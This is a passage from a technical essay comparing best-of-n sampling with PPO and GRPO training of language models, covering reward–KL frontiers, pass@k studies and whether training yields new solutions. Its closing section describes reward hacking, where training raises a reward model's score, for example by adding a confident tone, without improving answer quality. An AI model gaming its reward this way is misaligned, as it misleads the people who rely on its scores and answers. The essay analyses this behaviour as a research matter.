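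As β falls, the weights concentrate on the best output of the batch, and the estimated curve places that output's reward at a KL divergence of 9.21 nats. Best-of-10,000 obtains the same reward on average at no more than 8.21 nats, so the true frontier must be higher than the estimate at high divergences, and best-of-n may be further from optimal there than it appears. Monteiro Paes and colleagues observed the same bias with samples of 10 and 100. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly coincide over most of the range, so the finding is more secure at moderate divergences.

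The gap between best-of-n and the trained models is too large for this bias to explain, and correcting the bias would put PPO and GRPO even further below the frontier. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the settings. On BeaverTails, the best gain of individual PPO runs ranged from 0.918 to 2.084, and on TL;DR from 0.011 to 0.214, though the two highest PPO runs on TL;DR were too noisy for the main comparison. The paper also infers a "structural limitation" of reinforcement learning from two small models, which is a narrow basis.

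Still, the result agrees with the 2022 experiments, in which PPO also needed far more divergence than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues suggested that best-of-n searches close to the base model, while each PPO update starts from the result of the previous one, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. This growth can't fully explain the difference, because replicator dynamics with a normally distributed reward keeps the model on the frontier even though the gain is proportional to time and the divergence to the square of time. The extra divergence has to come from changes that don't raise the reward.

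### Where the extra divergence may come from

One possible explanation is GRPO's tendency to favour the most common correct mode. Suppose that 30% of the base model's answers are correct, with one method accounting for 3% and 27 other methods for 1% each. Replicator dynamics would bring the success rate close to 100% with a KL divergence of −log 0.30, or 1.20 nats. If the most common method displaces the others, the same success rate requires −log 0.03, or 3.51 nats. The additional 2.3 nats only make the answers less varied. Nobody has tested whether this happened in Apple's runs, where the rewards came from reward models and two outputs rarely received the same reward.

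Sampling error also adds to the divergence. With groups of 16, a mode that makes up 10% of the model's outputs has an observed share that varies by about 7.5 percentage points from group to group. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, and the mathematics is the same as in a standard model of a small breeding population. The random changes average out in the reward but not in the divergence, because moving away from the base model in any direction increases the divergence.

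Shared weights have a similar effect. An update that raises the reward on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, and may alter their style without improving them. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting any reward, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

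The KL penalty should discourage such changes, but in Apple's GRPO runs it was probably too weak to have much effect. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so for a normally distributed reward, the optimum trade-off between reward and a penalty of β lies about 1/(2β²) nats from the base model. The strongest penalty was 0.02 in the BeaverTails runs and 0.1 in the TL;DR runs, which puts the optimum at 1,250 nats and 50 nats respectively. Both are far beyond the range of the plots, so the plotted checkpoints were still far from the optimum. The 2022 PPO experiments used no KL penalty, except in runs that tested one.

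### What the comparison leaves out

A higher reward at the same divergence doesn't necessarily mean better answers. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the reward at a given divergence rose, but the gold score, which stood in for true quality, did not measurably improve. The penalty affected the gold score about as much as stopping training earlier did, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the settings.

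They also plotted the gold score against the reward, leaving out divergence, and the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. A developer who cares about quality and has no particular reason to limit divergence could therefore prefer the method that looks worse on the reward–KL plot. Apple's experiments don't test this, because they scored the outputs with the same reward models that guided selection and training.

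The plot also leaves out the compute needed to answer requests. The best-of-n figure of 2.722 on BeaverTails is the highest over n up to 10,000, and using n = 10,000 would mean generating and scoring 10,000 answers for every request. The best GRPO model achieved 77% of the estimated optimum with one answer per request and no reward model at inference. Training also takes a lot of compute, but it happens only once, so whether it saves compute overall depends on how many requests the model will serve.

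Beyond a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base model, best-of-n on complete outputs needs too many draws to be practical. A trained model still needs only one draw per output, even if its reward is far below the highest achievable at that divergence.

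## Whether policy-gradient training reaches outputs that sampling cannot

Best-of-n can only return an output that the base model produces within n draws. Policy-gradient training changes the model's weights, so it could produce outputs that such sampling would not reach, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Some hold that training only raises the probability of outputs the base model already produces occasionally. Breeders would call this selection on standing variation, because the useful variants were already in the population. Others hold that training also produces outputs that the base model practically never would, which would be new variation.

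### The large-k test and its weaknesses

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test, which compares the base and trained models' pass@k at large k, often in the hundreds. If the trained model leads at k = 1 but the base model catches up at large k, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model already had. If the trained model solves problems the base model can't solve in the same number of attempts, training has extended what the model can do.

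If a trained model solves a problem that the base model failed, that does not prove the base model could never have solved it. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, and each model gets 256 attempts. The base model would fail every attempt 77% of the time, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once. The trained model would usually appear to have gained a new ability, although training had only made an existing solution fifty times as common.

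Lucky guesses distort the test in the other direction. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Researchers also often run the test with a sampler that discards unlikely tokens, which makes some solutions impossible to sample at any k.

### The crossover

The best-known use of the test is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared the base models of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions of each that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They used six benchmarks, with k up to 128 on most and up to 1,024 on AIME24 and AMC23, two sets of competition problems. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics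 problems with pictures.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. On a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

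Guessing explains little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Of 25 such questions for the base model, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The programming results are also hard to get by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

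In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and measured it at several stages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
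| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In this experiment, the size of the base model's lead at large k depends on when training stops, though Yue and colleagues describe the base models as consistently ahead. On the Omni-MATH test problems, the first 150 steps brought more than four fifths of the gain in pass@1 and less than a sixth of the loss in pass@256. On MATH500, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model at that point, even with 256 attempts. Of the six training algorithms they compared, Reinforce++ produced a model that finished ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets, by less than a percentage point on each. The loss of coverage looks more like a result of long training than an immediate effect of policy gradients.

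Less varied answers explain only part of the loss. When the trained model's temperature was raised until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty during training barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. In breeding terms, this is like bringing in animals from another herd.

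### Why gains on some problems can cost others

Best-of-n with an accurate checker never lowers the success rate on any problem, but training can, because the same weights answer every problem. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses this effect with a simple model, in which a policy is a set of probabilities for solution strategies that all prompts share. Training multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor proportional to exp(τ · f) (an exponential tilt), where f is the strategy's average success rate over all prompts and τ is the amount of training.

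Suppose strategy A solves 80% of the problems and strategy B solves only the other 20%. The base model uses each strategy half the time, so its success rate is 50% on every problem. After training, the model uses A 95% of the time.

| k | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 82.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

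The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 3, but the trained model can still produce both strategies and nearly catches up by k = 100. A crossover therefore shows that training has made some solutions rarer, which is a smaller loss than removing them.

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. The crossover also requires that the prompts on which the base model does worst depend only on strategies with below-average success. Otherwise, the trained model can get worse on some prompts and still lead at every k. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, as a habit of checking arithmetic might be, training can raise pass@1 without lowering the success rate on any prompt. If each prompt had its own policy, training with the full gradient would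 never lower any prompt's success rate, so there would be no crossover.

The theorem explains how a crossover can arise, but it doesn't settle whether training finds new solutions. Liu concludes that reinforcement cannot widen what a model can solve, but the set-up assumes this by fixing the list of strategies and their success rates. Liu checked the results on simulated cases, not on newly trained models.

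*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses in coverage to "boundary" prompts, which the base model rarely answers correctly in one attempt but can solve in many. Training samples only a few answers per prompt, so the model can settle on a wrong approach before it samples a rare correct answer. Coverage can't fall much on prompts that the base model can't solve at all, because it is already low.

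If this is right, changing the training objective should help. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train for the best of K outputs instead of for the average output. With a pass/fail checker, the objective for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate. Its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

K · (1 − p)^(K−1)

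For K = 8, this factor is about 0.06 when p is 50% and 7.5 when p is 1%, so training gives far more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. On five mathematics benchmarks, their version raised average pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with an earlier method for the same objective. Because the earlier method also trains the model, these gains don't show whether training went beyond the base model.

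### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher after training because it more often answers before reaching the token limit. Reasoning models write long derivations, and an evaluation counts a derivation as wrong if it is cut off before the answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from other sources of improvement in 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the reasoning model its developers started from.

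Yang splits the change in pass@1 into three parts. Two of them are "finishing", the gain from giving an answer within the limit more often, and "reliability", the gain from being right more often once finished. Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, and the trained model finishes 90% and gets 85% of those right. Pass@1 rises from 48% to 76.5%. Finishing accounts for 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5 points and reliability for 0.60 × 0.05 = 3 points.

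The remaining part, "reach", covers problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. It is the trained model's success rate on those problems minus the starting model's success rate on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts, with both counted as shares of the whole test set. The subtraction is necessary because a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. With a 20% success rate, it fails all eight attempts 17% of the time.

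At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Much of this gain disappears if the starting model has a higher token limit. On problems where training had improved both finishing and accuracy at 4,000 tokens, the trained models averaged 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Sixteen of the trained models came from starting models that already finished nearly all of their physics answers at the limit used in training. For these sixteen, reliability contributed 3.2 percentage points on physics and finishing contributed 0.2.

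Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 cases in which a trained model had solved a physics problem that its starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. For each of 121 of these cases, Yang drew 56 more answers from the starting model, which solved the problem in 87 cases. After further sampling and reading, only five of the 144 cases still showed a difference in physics. In the others, the starting model could also solve the problem, the trained model's advantage vanished in new samples, or the two answers differed only in form.

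These results support the view that training mostly amplifies existing abilities, at least in models that have already learned from a stronger reasoner. The main physics set is slightly biased toward this view because it excludes problems that an 8-billion-parameter model never solved. However, reach was still at most 1.8 points on a harder set without this filter.

### Trained models that stay ahead

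Other experiments did find problems that only the trained model could solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved a sizeable share of them at some point in training, both on mathematics problems like those in the training set and on a separate benchmark. As training went on, the model stopped solving other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. Average pass@256 can therefore stay level while the model starts solving some problems and stops solving others, and the curves of Yue and colleagues would not show those changes.

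ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, also reported a larger set of solvable problems. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the set grew most where the starting model was weak. Yang tested the successor, ProRL v2, which its developers trained for 3,000 steps. With answers limited to 8,000 tokens, as in its training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more of them. But it accounted for two of the five physics wins that held up, and its reach would be 6.7 points if the count included problems that the starting model never got right and sometimes failed to finish. No other model in Yang's comparison would exceed 2 points by that count. The evidence for prolonged training is therefore mixed on physics, which may not be where such training helps most.

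Wang and colleagues provide the clearest example of a trained model that stays ahead of its starting model. Their models take a programming problem in English and write a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The specification states which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, and its acceptance depends on test cases and language-model judges. The 27-billion-parameter starting model had already been fine-tuned on 19,492 examples, some written by another model.

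Within 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of 300 test problems, and the model after reinforcement learning solved 96.3%. The second model passed 85.7% with eight attempts per problem. It solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved.

The fine-tuned model was still improving at k = 256, but its gains were shrinking, with the last three doublings of k adding 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 percentage points. If each further doubling added two thirds as much as the one before, the fine-tuned model would level off at about 91%, still below the trained model.

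The training reward may explain why this result differs from that of Yue and colleagues. With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output fails. Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for how far a failed specification got, such as 0.1 if it did not compile and 0.4 if it failed only the final quality check. No specification passed in 37% of the 27-billion-parameter model's groups, but the partial scores differed within 87.9% of those groups, so training could still favour the better failures, much as a breeder selects the heaviest animals when none has reached the target weight. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to repair its own failed attempts using compiler messages and judges' comments, which best-of-n does not use.

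The fine-tuned model may still have been able to solve the 33 extra problems at rates well below 1%. Some of the lead may also come from learning what the judges accept, since training and testing used the same kind of acceptance criteria and an expert confirmed only 90 of 100 accepted specifications. But pass@1 rose from 57.3% to 91.9% on a benchmark with expert-written reference specifications, so most of the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of the judges.

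Nobody has shown that the model trained with reinforcement learning exceeds the original Qwen3.8-27B at large k, because the comparison uses the fine-tuned version as its baseline. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved in four attempts from 14.3% to 40.7%, so it may have supplied much of the variation that reinforcement learning then selected from.

### What a divergence of 30 nats means

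Another argument for novelty is the size of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can move a model 30 nats or more from its base model. Threshold rejection would need e³⁰, or about 10¹³, draws per output to move that far. No one could sample that much, so the trained model must be doing something that sampling can't do in practice.

This is true of complete outputs, but it doesn't make them strange. The divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A divergence of 30 nats over 1,000 tokens averages 0.03 nats per token, which is about the divergence from raising one option's probability from 50% to 62%.

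Greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most likely token, can be just as far from the base model. If those tokens typically have a probability of 97%, a 1,000-token greedy answer has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰ under ordinary sampling, so greedy decoding is about 30 nats from the base model. Best-of-n would need trillions of draws to return that exact text reliably.

Reinforcement learning seems to move models partly in this direction. For two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues computed the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers. Perplexity measures how unlikely the average token is. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to the lowest among the base model's own answers, so their tokens were, on average, typical of the base model. But an average can hide one rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depended on an idea with a probability of one in a million,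 that step would add 13.8 nats to the total negative log-probability and raise the perplexity by only 1.4%.

Many small selections can also together change what the model can solve. If a problem has 43 steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time, a complete solution has a probability of about one in 9 trillion. A model that always got every step right would be 30 nats from its base. Training on this problem with a pass/fail reward would not work, because a correct sample would almost never appear.

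Training on shorter problems could still teach the model to solve the 43-step problem. If a problem has only three of these steps, one attempt in eight succeeds, which is enough for GRPO to learn from. If that training raises the success rate of each step to 95% and the improvement carries over, the model solves the 43-step problem 11% of the time. The base model often takes each step in that solution, but it would practically never produce the whole solution. Similarly, the Virginia chickens became far heavier than their founders, and they owed much of their weight to variants that the founders probably already carried.

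Training can therefore amplify steps that the starting model already produces and still yield whole solutions that are new. Yang's comparisons of individual steps are consistent with this. In a random sample of derivation pairs where the trained model was right and the starting model wrong, a human reader confirmed ten steps that the starting model's derivation lacked. Nine of the ten appeared elsewhere in the starting model's samples.

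The argument is weakest in assuming that improved steps carry over to other problems. In a small experiment, Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10% to 28%, but its results on 293 other hard problems and on a held-out set did not change. The training lasted at most 60 updates, about a fiftieth as many as ProRL v2, so the experiment provides little evidence about what longer training can do.

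### Training on human preferences

In all of these pass@k results, a program or a panel of judges can mark each output as pass or fail. In preference-based RLHF, a reward model scores each answer, and there is usually no threshold above which an answer counts as correct. The nearest equivalent of pass@k is the average highest score among k outputs, which Takashiro and colleagues train for. None of the studies described here compares a preference-trained model with its base model on this measure at large k.

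The preference experiments from the previous section give indirect evidence. Over the range of divergences measured in Apple's tests, no PPO or GRPO run matched the reward that best-of-n got from the base model, so training did not reach rewards that sampling couldn't. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, however, PPO reached higher quality than best-of-n, as measured by peak gold score, even though both used the same kind of reward model.

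Preference training probably moves a model further from the base model than training with a checker does. A reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, so nearly every group of outputs produces an update, as with the partial credit in the Lean experiment. Training can then move step by step towards outputs that the base model would almost never write. This leads to extremal Goodhart, because the reward model is less reliable on outputs so unlike its training data.

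Training can also raise reward without the usual gain in quality, which best-of-n can't. Suppose reward and quality are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. As in the earlier example, best-of-1,000 then raises quality by half as much as reward, 1.62 against 3.24. Training could instead raise reward by 3.24 without changing quality, for instance by adding a confident tone to every answer. If the variances and the correlation stay the same, the KL divergence from the base model is 7.0 nats for this change, compared with 5.2 nats for the exponential tilt with the same gain in reward.

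A strong enough KL penalty would favour the tilt, but training might not reach it if the penalty is weak or if the weights make tone easier to change than substance. The difference would not show up in the reward alone, so a large-k comparison for preference training would need people or a separate judge to rate the best outputs of both models.
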